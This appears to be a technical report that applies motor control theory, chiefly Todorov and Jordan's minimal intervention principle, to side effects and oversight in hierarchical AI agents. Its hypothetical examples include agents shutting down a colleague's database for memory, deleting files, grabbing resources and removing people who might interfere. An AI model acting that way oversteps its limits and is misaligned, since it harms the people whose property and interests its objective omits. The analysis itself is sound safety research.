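# Task-irrelevant dimensions in hierarchical agents: what motor control theory suggests about side effects and oversight

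## Background: redundant control, hierarchical agents and unspecified variables

Motor control is the study of how nervous systems move bodies, and one of its standard examples is touching a point with a fingertip. The target determines where the fingertip must end up but leaves the elbow free to move. For example, a person can rest a finger on a table and swing the elbow up and down without lifting the finger. Researchers have found that the nervous system mostly corrects deviations that would spoil the touch and leaves the others uncorrected. Artificial agents have similar freedom, and the variables their tasks leave unspecified may include the state of someone else's files or furniture.

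This freedom exists because the arm can move in more independent ways, called degrees of freedom, than the task fixes. Levac, Huber and Sternad (2019), in *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality*, count seven in the arm without the hand and three for the target, since three coordinates fix a point in space. The seven are three rotations at the shoulder, the bend of the elbow, the twist of the forearm and two directions of bending at the wrist. The surplus is called redundancy, and it allows many different postures to achieve the goal equally well. Moving the fingertip off the target changes a task-relevant dimension because it alters success at the task, while swinging the elbow with the fingertip still in place changes a task-irrelevant one.

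Ordinary tasks have redundancy at several levels at once, as Levac and colleagues illustrate with hammering. For any one position of the hammer, the arm can be in infinitely many configurations. The hammer can also reach the anvil by infinitely many paths, and if the target is a line rather than a point, any spot along it counts as a hit.

### Bernstein's problem

The hammer example goes back to Nikolai Bernstein (1896–1966), a Russian physiologist who published his first analysis of the hammer stroke in 1923. Biryukova and Sirotkina (2020), in *Forward to Bernstein*, describe his method. He photographed people at equal time intervals while they hammered, walked, played the piano or ate with a spoon, then used the positions of their joints to calculate velocities, accelerations and muscle torques. According to *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools*, he found that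 when professional blacksmiths hammered, the path of the hammer's tip varied less from stroke to stroke than the path of any joint in the arm that held it. If each joint were controlled independently, the errors of shoulder, elbow and wrist would tend to add up at the tip, so the joints must have been compensating for one another.

Bernstein thought that the main difficulty of coordination lay in "the extreme abundance of degrees of freedom" (quoted in *A Vexing Question in Motor Control*, 2022). This is the degrees-of-freedom problem, the question of how the nervous system produces one movement when endlessly many would do. Part of his answer was that the learner solves the same problem again each time, by slightly different means, rather than settling on a single movement and replaying it. In his 1967 book, he described practice as "a particular type of repetition without repetition" (quoted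 in brettworks' *Notes On Practice As Repetition Without Repetition*, 2022).

Later work confirmed the pattern in many activities besides blacksmithing. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan cite many behaviours in which individual degrees of freedom fluctuate more than the quantities that matter for the task. They also cite experiments in which people whose movements were disturbed partway through still completed the task, but without returning to the movement they would otherwise have made. Their companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), calls it "especially puzzling" that people reach goals so reliably with movements they can rarely reproduce in detail.

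People's reaches are still remarkably alike, both from one attempt to the next and from one person to another. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) find this surprising, given all the ways there are to reach for a cup of coffee. In simple reaching, the hand tends to follow a nearly straight path, with a speed that rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. Reaches resemble one another on average, but they vary around that average, and they vary more in the directions that do not matter for the task.

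Researchers still disagree about whether redundancy is a problem. De and Latash (2026), in *Stability of movement by a multi-element system*, contrast Bernstein's "problem of motor redundancy" with a later view, the "bliss of motor abundance". In the later view, the spare degrees of freedom are useful because they help keep the important variables stable. For example, if one finger presses too lightly, another can press harder.

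### Feedback, cost and noise

A controller turns information about the current situation into commands. In a person it is the nervous system, and in a machine it is usually a program. Under feedback control, the controller keeps measuring the results of its commands and uses them to adjust the next ones, as a driver does by watching the lane and making small turns of the wheel.

Bodies are hard to control in this way because feedback is noisy and delayed, muscles respond slowly, and energy is strictly limited (Salatiello, 2026, *From Modules to Movement*). Almani and colleagues explain that the senses may also supply only part of the relevant information. The usual theory is therefore that the nervous system works from an estimate that combines the latest sensory signals with a prediction based on the commands it has just sent.

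Noise here means random disturbance in sensory signals and muscle output. In muscles it grows with the strength of the command, so a hard push is less precise than a gentle one. Cost is the score the theory assigns to a movement, where lower is better. It typically combines the size of the miss with the effort spent. Under these assumptions, a correction adds to the cost because it takes effort, and it may also introduce more noise. Todorov and Jordan's minimal intervention principle starts from that observation and holds that the best controller corrects deviations only when they interfere with the task.

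The theory's weak point, when applied to people, is that their cost function is unknown. A researcher has to guess it and check whether the predicted movements look right. *A Vexing Question in Motor Control* raises this as an objection, adds that the required computations are hard to explain in terms of neurons, and prefers a rival account based on force fields acting on an internal model of the body. Almani and colleagues are more sympathetic to the theory, but they still count a single cost function that covers many kinds of movement among the field's unmet challenges. Artificial agents are easier to study in this respect because their designers write an objective, either as a reward for training or as an instruction, although what a trained system pursues can differ from that objective.

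### Following a plan and pursuing a goal

A reach can be organised in two broad ways. In the first, a planner picks one trajectory from all those that would work, and a second mechanism then makes the arm follow it. This resolves the redundancy before the movement begins. It is computationally convenient, and engineers often use it. In the second, the controller chooses at each moment the command that best serves the goal from the arm's current position.

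The difference shows when something disturbs the movement. Suppose someone bumps the reacher's elbow halfway to the target, but the fingertip stays on course. A controller that follows a planned trajectory for every joint detects an error and pulls the elbow back, whereas one that pursues the goal directly has nothing to correct, so the elbow stays roughly where the bump put it.

Todorov, Li and Pan (2005), in *From Task Parameters to Motor Synergies*, criticise the first method on this ground. A plan for the joints contains no information about which of its details matter, so the execution system has to reproduce all of them. This wastes energy. It also increases error, because strong commands are noisy. Todorov and Jordan add that pursuing the goal directly is an advantage only when there is redundancy and some uncertainty, and when the movement lasts long enough for feedback to arrive.

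Trajectory-following is wasteful, but it protects whatever the plan happened to fix, a benefit that motor control researchers have little reason to value. If the plan keeps the elbow tucked in, a glass beside the arm is safe, even though nobody mentioned the glass. Anyone who wanted to know in advance where the elbow would go could also read the plan. A controller that pursues only the fingertip goal provides neither this protection nor this advance information.

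### Hierarchical agents

An agent here is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. In a hierarchical agent, the upper level sets goals based on a reduced description of the situation, called the summary state. The lower level has access to the details and carries out those goals.

A robot arm is the simplest case. In the scheme that Todorov and colleagues propose, the lower level receives the full state of the arm and sends the upper level a more compact description, which might be little more than the position of the hand. The upper level monitors progress and issues commands to change that description, for example by moving the hand left. The lower level then works out motor commands that produce the change using the least energy. They based the scheme on the nervous system, where lower circuits receive rich sensory input and respond before the rest of the brain has had time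 to react. It appeals to engineers because the upper level has a much smaller problem to solve.

Agents built from language models often have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a lead agent that plans the work, delegates parts of it to sub-agents and combines their reports. Suppose a lead agent needs to make a program's failing tests pass. It delegates this to a sub-agent that can edit files and run commands, and gets back a short report that the tests now pass. Many different edits could have led to the same report. This is redundancy in the same sense as with the elbow, although the space of possible edits is far larger and nobody has a clear list of its dimensions.

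The two cases differ in ways that limit how much carries over from one to the other. In the robot, the designer chose a fixed function that computes the summary from the arm's state. A language-model sub-agent writes its own report, so the summary's contents can change from one occasion to the next. The robot's lower level also has no task of its own. Todorov and colleagues stress that it only converts commands into motor signals, instant by instant. A sub-agent may have an assignment that takes hours and a good deal of planning.

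### Irrelevant to the objective, important to people

In most reaching experiments, the elbow's position does not matter, so researchers can treat variation in task-irrelevant dimensions as harmless. Todorov and colleagues even treat it as the mark of an exceptionally well-designed system. This judgement is reasonable when the person moving is also the one who would suffer from a badly placed elbow, but the variation may still harm others.

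Suppose the glass of water is again beside the arm. The objective "touch the point" doesn't mention the glass, but the glass's owner wants it to stay upright. The glass is then an unspecified variable, meaning something that people care about but that the agent's objective or instructions leave out. Calling a variable "task-irrelevant" means only that it doesn't matter to the agent's objective, so it may still be important to people. This report is about variables that are task-irrelevant but important.

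Some unspecified variables are relevant to the task. If the glass is well clear of every sensible path to the target, what happens to it doesn't affect the touch. But if it stands directly between the hand and the target, going around it takes extra effort, so minimising effort favours going straight through. The owner's wishes and the wording of the objective are the same in both cases. Similarly, a folder of old records may be irrelevant to an agent told to make a program run faster, but if the disk is nearly full, deleting the folder might be the quickest way to speed the program up.

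A variable's relevance can also change during a task. Todorov and Jordan point out that at the moment of contact, all arm postures that put the fingertip on the target are equivalent. Earlier in the reach, postures that put the fingertip in the same place may not be equivalent, because some can make the rest of the movement easier or harder. A variable that doesn't affect the final result may therefore still affect how the agent achieves it.

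### Two expectations

Here, a side effect is a change in an unspecified variable that results from what the agent does or leaves uncorrected. Oversight means people checking an agent and, where necessary, correcting or stopping it. They may approve a plan before the agent acts, watch individual actions or inspect the results. With a hierarchical agent, they also have to choose which level to check. Checking the goals and reports at the upper level is quick, but they then rely on the same summaries that the upper level uses. Checking the details at the lower level takes far more time.

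Motor control theory and work on AI safety suggest different answers to what happens to unspecified variables when a capable hierarchical agent pursues its objective. Motor control theory suggests that nothing corrects these variables, so small disturbances accumulate into undirected drift. Work on AI safety suggests that the agent pushes them into harmful states, and some theorists argue that optimisation drives variables missing from the objective to extreme values. Such a change is a directed side effect, meaning that the agent causes it because it makes the task easier or reduces the resources it requires.

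In principle, wandering and pushing are easy to tell apart. If an agent does the same task many times from the same starting point, wandering spreads the outcomes widely around an unchanged average, while pushing shifts the average. The difference also matters for oversight. An occasional inspection that puts things back in order might be enough to contain slow drift, but it would do much less against a directed side effect, because the agent would have the same reason to cause it again on the next run. No published work appears to make the full comparison between human movement and AI agents, so any conclusion carried over from one to the other is an inference that has to be checked against evidence from the agents.

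## Theory: why an optimal controller leaves some deviations uncorrected

The minimal intervention principle is a mathematical result, so it applies to any controller that meets its conditions, whether it acts on muscles, motors or files. Todorov and Jordan derive it from the observation that corrections take effort, and their derivation shows which deviations go uncorrected and why.

### Deviations that cost nothing

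The system's state at any moment is a list of numbers, x. For an arm, these might be the angle and speed of each joint and the activation of each muscle. The controller sends commands, u, also a list of numbers. Each moment adds a cost that depends on the state and the command, and the optimal controller is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

The derivation depends on the cost-to-go, v(x), which is the total future cost expected from state x if the controller acts optimally from then on. For a driver heading home, the cost-to-go from a junction could be the travel time by the best route. Two junctions can be far apart and still have the same cost-to-go.

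Now suppose that the controller performs the same task many times. Its movements have an average trajectory, and on any one attempt the state will be off that average by some deviation, Δx. The deviation changes the cost-to-go by

Δv = v(x + Δx) − v(x).

Todorov and Jordan call the deviation redundant if Δv is zero, meaning that the controller's expected performance is the same from its current state as from its usual one.

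Li, Todorov and Pan use a simpler definition in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of Redundant Biomechanical Systems*. They call a task redundant when its cost depends on the state only through a smaller set of variables, such as the position of the hand relative to the target. However, as the earlier example of arm postures showed, the hand's present position is not enough to determine whether a deviation matters until the end of the movement, when no future cost remains.

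A puck has to be on a line in one second's time, and only its position at that moment counts. Halfway through, the puck is where it should be but is moving 10 centimetres per second too fast. It will miss by 5 centimetres unless the controller acts, so the deviation isn't redundant. The same error in speed at the final instant would be redundant, because no time would remain for it to affect the puck's position.

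For systems that change linearly, the calculation starts at the last step, where the cost-to-go is just the task cost, and works backwards. At each earlier step, the cost-to-go is that step's task cost plus the next step's cost-to-go, carried back through the equations that describe how the system moves. A deviation that is harmless now but would raise the task cost three steps later therefore already raises the cost-to-go. Li and colleagues had to allow for this when they designed a controller for a simulated arm. Their reaching task scored only the hand's position, but they also gave the controller the hand's velocity and the net muscle force on it, because position alone would have described the arm's dynamics too poorly.

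The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file and the current tests still pass. If a later step of the task reads that file, the deletion has raised the cost-to-go, and an optimal agent would restore the file. If no later step reads it, the deletion is redundant, meaning it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged, so the agent has no reason to restore the file, even if the file's owner wanted to keep it.

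### From cost to command

The next step is to find the best command. Todorov and Jordan split the system's motion into a part that happens by itself and a part that the commands produce:

change in x = a(x) + B(x)u + noise.

Here a(x) is the passive motion, such as an arm falling under gravity, and the matrix B describes how commands move the state. The derivation assumes that the effort term of the cost is the square of the command, weighted by a matrix R, and that the noise grows in proportion to the command. The part of the cost that depends on the state has no such restriction, so the result covers realistic bodies and many kinds of task.

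Let g be the slope (or gradient) of the cost-to-go, which is a list of how fast future cost rises as each state variable increases. The optimal command is then

u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀg.

Reading the formula from right to left, the slope g points in the direction in which future cost rises fastest. Multiplying by Bᵀ picks out the part of that slope that the commands can affect. The matrix Z sets the penalty for acting, so multiplying by its inverse makes the command smaller when the penalty is larger. The minus sign points the command towards lower future cost.

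To measure correction, Todorov and Jordan multiply the deviation by the motion that the command produces in the opposite direction. The result is positive if the controller pushes the state back, zero if it doesn't push along that line, and negative if it pushes the state further away.

A deviation also changes the slope. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost-to-go, which describes how the slope changes from place to place, the slope after the deviation is roughly g + HΔx. Putting this into the two definitions gives

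Δv ≈ Δx · (g + HΔx)

correction ≈ Δx · M(g + HΔx), where M = BZ⁻¹Bᵀ.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Both lines combine the same two vectors, the deviation and the slope of the cost-to-go at the state the deviation leads to. If that slope is zero, both products are zero, so the deviation adds nothing to the cost-to-go and the controller does not correct it. The slope can be zero for infinitely many deviations when H is singular, which means that the slope stays the same along at least one direction.

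The matrix M is positive semidefinite, so the controller tends to correct deviations more strongly when they increase the cost more. This holds on average but not for every deviation, because M can also mix directions. The same formula implies that the controller magnifies deviations that lead to lower-cost states.

The printed algebra has a small error. The expansion of Δv omits the usual factor of ½ on the second-order term, and with the factor restored, the two vectors match, up to scale, only where g is zero. The main conclusion still holds by a more direct argument. If the cost-to-go doesn't depend on some variable, then its slope doesn't either. If the system also responds to commands in the same way whatever the variable's value, then the optimal command is the same for every value, so the controller leaves deviations in that variable uncorrected.

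### Why correcting has a price

The matrix Z is the sum of R, which penalizes effort, and the extra cost expected from the noise that the command itself introduces. This second term depends on H, so the added noise counts only to the extent that it disturbs something that affects future cost.

The second term reflects how muscle noise grows with the command. *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Todorov, 2005) cites measurements showing that random fluctuations in muscle force increase linearly with the average force. Correcting a harmless displacement of the elbow therefore adds random force to the arm, some of which may reach the fingertip.

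Effort seems to matter more than variability, at least in one task. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, estimated that variability made up only about 13% of the cost function that best explained how people divided a force between two fingers, even though the experiment rewarded accuracy alone. Effort and variability are hard to separate in most other movements because, when noise grows with the command, keeping variability low means penalizing squared commands, which is the usual formula for effort.

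Either an effort penalty or command-dependent noise is enough to make an optimal controller leave redundant deviations uncorrected. Todorov shows that when noise doesn't depend on the command, the strength of the optimal corrections doesn't depend on the noise, but needless corrections still waste effort. Without an effort penalty or command-dependent noise, the controller's score would be the same whether or not it corrected a redundant deviation.

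In the supplementary notes to *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan report that when the effort penalty is too large, the optimal strategy is not to move at all. They therefore chose a penalty weight small enough not to interfere with the task but large enough to affect the simulated movements.

### Random problems and moving points

The algebra holds only for small deviations, and it doesn't show how the states are distributed after many commands. Todorov and Jordan used simulations to fill these gaps. They randomly generated 100 linear-quadratic control problems, in which the system changes linearly and the cost is a quadratic function of state and command. The problems included noisy sensors and noise that grew with the command. For each problem, they computed the optimal controller, then tried 100 random deviations at each point in time.

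Cost and correction were positively correlated at every time step. The cost-to-go also had a similar shape to the task cost, so directions that mattered to the task generally also affected future cost. States varied less in the directions where the task cost was higher. These are correlations across random problems, so they support the result only on average.

They then built two tasks that are easier to picture, each with two points that slide along a line, driven by separate motors. In the "Difference" task, the points start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop at the same place, but the task doesn't fix where. According to the supplementary notes, each point has a mass of one kilogram and half a second to move, and feedback arrives 50 milliseconds late. The points always stopped close together, but their meeting place varied substantially between attempts.

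In "Sum", the points start together and have to stop with their midpoint at zero, so if one stops 3 centimetres to the right of zero, the other should stop 3 centimetres to the left. This time the midpoint was consistent and the distance between the points varied. Only the cost function had changed, not the points or their motors, and the variation had moved to the direction that the new cost function ignored.

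So redundancy depends on the task as well as on the body or machine. *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* illustrates this with two-handed reaching, using two conditions in which the movements are physically similar. When each hand moves its own cursor, the cost function penalises each hand's distance from its own target, but when the two hands move one cursor, placed at their average position, one hand can compensate for the other. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that if two fingers have separate targets, the optimal controller for each finger does not depend on the other finger.

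Redundancy can also change during a movement. Todorov and Jordan simulated a point that had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a third. Its path varied less at the intermediate targets than between them. When they made one of those targets smaller, the variation there shrank further.

### Two variables with a fixed sum

A smaller example shows how uncorrected deviations build up. Two variables, x₁ and x₂, must add up to a target, T. They could be the forces of two fingers pressing on one scale, or the budgets of two departments that share a fixed total. Both start at T/2. At every step, independent random noise with a variance of 1 disturbs each of them. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the typical spread.)

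The controller measures the error e in the sum and removes it by changing each variable by −e/2. If effort is the sum of the squared commands, this equal split takes the least effort. Removing an error of 2 takes an effort of 1² + 1² = 2 when both variables change equally, but 2² = 4 when only one changes.

Each correction removes the whole error in the sum, leaving only the noise from the latest step. That noise combines two independent noises, each with a variance of 1, so the variance of the sum stays at 2 for as long as the process runs.

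The controller never corrects the difference, x₁ − x₂, because each correction changes both variables by the same amount. The variance of the difference therefore grows by 2 at each step and reaches 200 after 100 steps, which is a standard deviation of about 14. The difference drifts in individual runs, although its average across many runs is still zero.

An alternative controller could hold each variable at T/2. It would keep the sum equally accurate and stop the difference from drifting, but it would have to cancel both noises in full at every step, for a mean squared effort of 1 + 1 = 2. The controller that shares the correction has a squared effort of e²/2 per step, which averages 1 because e² averages 2.

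| | Shares the correction of the sum | Holds each variable at T/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of the difference after 100 steps | 200 | 2 |
| Mean squared effort per step | 1 | 2 |

The formulas above give the same answer. The cost-to-go depends only on the sum, so its slope is k for both variables, and the optimal command is the same for both. A deviation that raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1 changes the cost-to-go by k − k = 0. With a penalty on effort, the optimal controller removes slightly less than the whole error at each step, but still sends both variables the same command.

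In this version, holding both variables in place wastes effort without harming the sum, but with noisy commands it also makes the sum less accurate. Suppose each command adds noise with a spread equal to 40% of its size, the scale that *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* uses in its simpler simulations. The variance of the sum then settles at about 2.17 for the controller that shares the correction and 2.38 for the one that holds each variable. Holding the difference fixed therefore worsens performance on the task itself, raising the variance of the sum by about 10%.

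The drift matters only to someone who cares about the difference. If someone needed the difference to stay within 10 of zero, and the noise were normally distributed, about 48% of runs would be outside that range at step 100, and the controller's own score would not show it.

The difference drifts without limit only because nothing else restrains it. If it shrank by 10% per step on its own, its variance would level off at about 10.5. All of Todorov and Jordan's random problems used systems that settle this way, and many physical objects do too, because friction and gravity hold them in place. A deleted file does not come back by itself, so changes like deletion are closer to the case of unlimited drift.

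### When the result carries over to another agent

The result requires redundancy, noise in all directions, a penalty on acting, feedback, and behaviour that is close to optimal for a known objective. An arm plausibly meets all five conditions, but robots and software agents have to be checked case by case.

Redundancy is usually the easiest to establish. It disappears if the objective specifies every detail, as when a controller must follow a complete trajectory. Adding such details to the objective generally worsens performance on the original task, so designers have a reason to leave them out.

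Without noise, a redundant variable stays where it was, so there is no deviation to leave uncorrected. Todorov and Jordan therefore predict larger variation in task-irrelevant directions only if noise reaches the system in all directions. Even then, the principle doesn't determine how the variation will be distributed. *Constraints on neural redundancy* applied the idea to brain activity that has no effect on the output, and had to assume a distribution for that activity, for example that every level within a neuron's physical range was equally likely. The resulting predictions were inaccurate. A forecast of drift in an AI agent would need a similar assumption about what disturbs the agent's surroundings and how strongly.

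Some of that disturbance may be deliberate. *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?* (2026) describes a training method for a simulated body with 700 muscles. The method estimates which changes in muscle excitation least affect the body's motion over a short period, then concentrates the learner's random exploration on them. A learner trained this way would vary more in those directions than it would from accidental noise alone.

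The penalty on acting can take several forms. Guigon (2021), in *A computational theory for the production of limb movements*, lists only two requirements for the principle, noise that grows with the command and a good estimate of the current state. The two-variable example suggests that the noise requirement is stricter than necessary, since the difference still drifts in its basic version, which has constant noise and a penalty on effort. For a software agent, the penalty might be computing time or a limit on the number of steps. If extra actions carry almost no penalty, the theory gives no reason to expect that the agent will leave irrelevant changes alone, or that it will clean them up.

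A controller can respond only to what it detects. In Todorov's equations, the command depends on the estimated state, so a deviation that the sensors miss goes uncorrected even if it ruins the task. Poor sensing can also change the best strategy. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026) simulated reaching in a force field that made the movement unstable. With vision, the optimal controller responded to position errors more strongly than it did without the force field, and without vision it responded less strongly.

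Movements can vary more along task-irrelevant directions than along relevant ones even without feedback during the movement. In *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, Berret and Jean (2020) simulated an arm with six muscles that had to touch any point on a line. The muscle commands were fixed in advance and stiffened the arm by tensing opposing muscles against each other. The endpoints still varied more along the line than across it, which Berret and Jean call a "no intervention principle". Variation along an irrelevant direction is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. A better test is to disturb the agent partway through the task and see what it corrects.

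Perfect optimality, however, doesn't seem to be necessary. Guigon reports simulations in which a controller with no information about the statistics of the noise reproduced the same pattern as the fully optimal one. This is encouraging for applying the principle elsewhere, because Li and colleagues describe exact optimal controllers for complex systems as "extremely hard to design". But the theory doesn't cover the mistakes of a poor controller, which may make pointless corrections or miss important ones.

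The cost must also be known, and it must be the one the controller actually optimises. Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2021) observe in *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* that, under the principle, every task requirement must be part of a formulation the controller can access. If a designer omits the glass beside the arm from the objective, better optimisation will not add it. If training has given an agent a cost that differs from the written objective, its redundant directions follow from the learned cost, which its designers may not be able to write down.

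## Theory: what happens to a variable left out of the objective

A variable left out of the objective can still make the task easier or harder. For example, a glass between the hand and its target can make reaching harder. An optimal controller therefore doesn't treat all unspecified variables alike.

An agent might be told to make a program run faster on a shared server. Its instructions mention nothing else on the machine, which also holds a photo archive that the program never touches, a colleague's database that takes up memory the program could use, and a library that the program needs in order to start. If a stray command deleted both the archive and the library, the agent would have a reason to restore the library but not the archive. It also has a reason to shut down the database, since that would free memory. Their owners may care about all three equally.

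### Drift, push and accidental protection

The archive drifts, the agent actively changes the database, and doing the task happens to protect the library. Todorov and Jordan's result covers all three outcomes. Their controller leaves alone deviations that don't affect the objective, amplifies those that help it, and resists those that harm it.

This conclusion is about deviations from the average trajectory on a single attempt. A push that happens on every attempt is already part of the average. If the agent shuts down the database in every run, the database is off in the average run too, and a researcher who looked only at the variation between runs would find nothing unusual. To detect the push, the researcher would have to compare the average with the state before the agent started.

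Accidental protection also covers only the properties that the task uses, and only while the task uses them. The agent will keep the library's code intact but has no reason to keep the notes that a colleague left in the same folder.

### Lowering the weight on one concern

Most objectives combine several concerns, such as speed, accuracy and energy use. Todorov and Jordan prove a theorem about what happens when the balance between them changes. They write the total cost as

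w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ,

where each q is the cost of one concern and each w is its weight, which can't be negative. Every set of weights has an optimal controller, and under that controller each concern has an expected cost. The theorem holds that if w₁ falls while the other weights rise in proportion, the expected cost of the first concern does not fall. It strictly rises if the optimal controller is unique and the expected costs change smoothly and invertibly with the weights.

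Todorov and Jordan use geometry to prove this, but a shorter argument gives the weaker statement without the smoothness condition. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which controller is best, so the other weights can stay fixed while w₁ falls to a lower value, w₁′. Let A be the best controller at the old weight and B the best at the new one. Write e for the expected cost of the first concern and R for the weighted total of all the others. Since each controller is the best at its own weight,

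w₁e(A) + R(A) ≤ w₁e(B) + R(B)

w₁′e(B) + R(B) ≤ w₁′e(A) + R(A).

Adding the two lines and cancelling R leaves (w₁ − w₁′)(e(A) − e(B)) ≤ 0. Since w₁ − w₁′ is positive, e(B) is at least as large as e(A).

This argument still holds when w₁′ is zero, as it is for an agent whose designer left the concern out of the objective. The expected damage is then at least as high as at any positive weight.

Suppose a robot can carry a box across a room by three routes. The direct route takes 10 seconds and has a 30% chance of knocking over a vase. A slight detour takes 12 seconds and has a 2% chance, and a wide detour takes 16 seconds and avoids the vase entirely. The robot minimises its time plus a penalty, in seconds, for breaking the vase.

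| Penalty for a broken vase | Best route | Time | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | Wide detour | 16 seconds | 0% |
| 50 seconds | Slight detour | 12 seconds | 2% |
| 0 | Direct | 10 seconds | 30% |

The theorem gives the direction of the change in expected damage but not its size. If the vase stood in another room, its chance of breaking would be zero at every weight. The theorem also doesn't distinguish drift from push, since expected damage can rise either because the agent stops making corrections or because it starts to take advantage of the change. Finally, the theorem applies only if the other weights keep their proportions. If a designer leaves out the vase but also adds a heavy penalty for bumping into furniture, the vase may end up safer.

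### From indifference to extreme values

A standard example in AI safety comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and has a vase of water in its path. The paper argues that the robot will probably knock the vase over, because an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to everything else. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption.

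Indifference alone would only let the omitted variable drift. Amodei and colleagues give a reason the agent might push it, which is that the agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". In the table above, the advantage is two seconds. An indifferent agent gives the damage no weight, so the size of the damage doesn't affect its choice.

They also argue that drift is worrying because people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This is plausible for an office or a file system, where most random changes break something, but it would be less plausible for the elbow in a reaching experiment, where many positions are equally good.

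Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He says "often" but doesn't state the conditions there. An omitted variable is pushed to an extreme only if it is linked in some way to the variables in the objective. If a delivery van's only objective is to arrive early, its fuel consumption will go to the maximum because driving faster uses more fuel. The colour of its paint is also left out of the objective, but it stays the same because it has no effect on when the van arrives.

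One such link is the use of resources. In the passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell also says that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources to succeed at its task. If he is right, many variables that look unrelated to a task become relevant to a capable agent, because almost anything people own can serve as a resource. Writing complete objectives is unlikely to solve the problem, since Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave the laboratory.

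Critics have questioned whether the claim holds for modest goals. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, it's likely to be true of an agent that makes as many widgets as possible, but less obviously true of one that has to make 15. The same post then argues that the modest goal has a similar problem. If the agent's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected score is

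−variance of v − (average of v − 15)².

Ordinary production can bring the average to 15, but an agent can always reduce the variance further. It could do so by building spare capacity, taking over suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

This objection matters for motor control theory too, because a controller that holds a hand on a target is also reducing variance. In Todorov and Jordan's model, a penalty on effort limits this. The widget agent's score has no such penalty, so the argument is strongest for agents that face almost no penalty for acting.

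*AGI is likely to be cautious* raises a different objection, that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. An uncertain agent would tend to avoid irreversible changes, in case it later needed what it had destroyed. In the terms used here, uncertainty raises the cost-to-go of a deletion, so it accidentally protects what the objective leaves out. It would protect the photo archive only while the agent thought the archive might help with its own goal, and a backup copy might serve that purpose just as well. The post concedes that this caution probably doesn't make human survival any more likely.

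### Shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the claim about extreme values precise. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. A robot optimises a score that depends on only some of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and C increases strictly with every attribute, so increasing any one attribute leaves less room for the others.

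Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute included in its objective. Its score would go up, so it can't have finished optimising.

In one example of the model, a system recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's score.

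Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. If the system treats the attributes in each pair alike and always uses the full budget, it goes through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

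Total value follows the same pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, rising at first, then levelling off and falling. The system's score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The loss is limited in this example because the constraint uses squared values, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget again.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of value. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually takes total value below any chosen level. One way to meet the first condition is diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue is worth less to people relative to the resources it uses.

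Indifference leads to harm here because of the assumption that the variables share a budget. If revenue and engagement instead have a budget of 50 for the sum of their squares, and diversity and well-being have a separate budget of 50, the system can raise revenue and engagement from 1 to 5 each, but lowering diversity frees nothing it can use. If diversity and well-being start at 5 and stay there, total value rises from 12 to 20.

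With separate budgets, nothing protects diversity either. The system's score would be the same if diversity fell to zero, so whether diversity stays at 5 depends on what disturbs it. The model has no noise, so it can't produce the drift that Todorov and Jordan describe. It also can't protect an omitted attribute by accident, since lowering one always frees resources and never hinders the robot. In effect, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every omitted variable is like the database on the shared server. Their theorems are informative about variables that compete with the task for money, space, time or attention, but they don't show how common such variables are.

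Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what would prevent the loss. If the robot kept every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its score would be a real gain for people. But like the controller in the previous section that held each of its two variables at T/2, the robot would use resources to control things that don't affect its score. It would also need to know which attributes to hold constant, and the problem arises because nobody listed them. Penalties for side effects are meant to get around this by restricting change in general.

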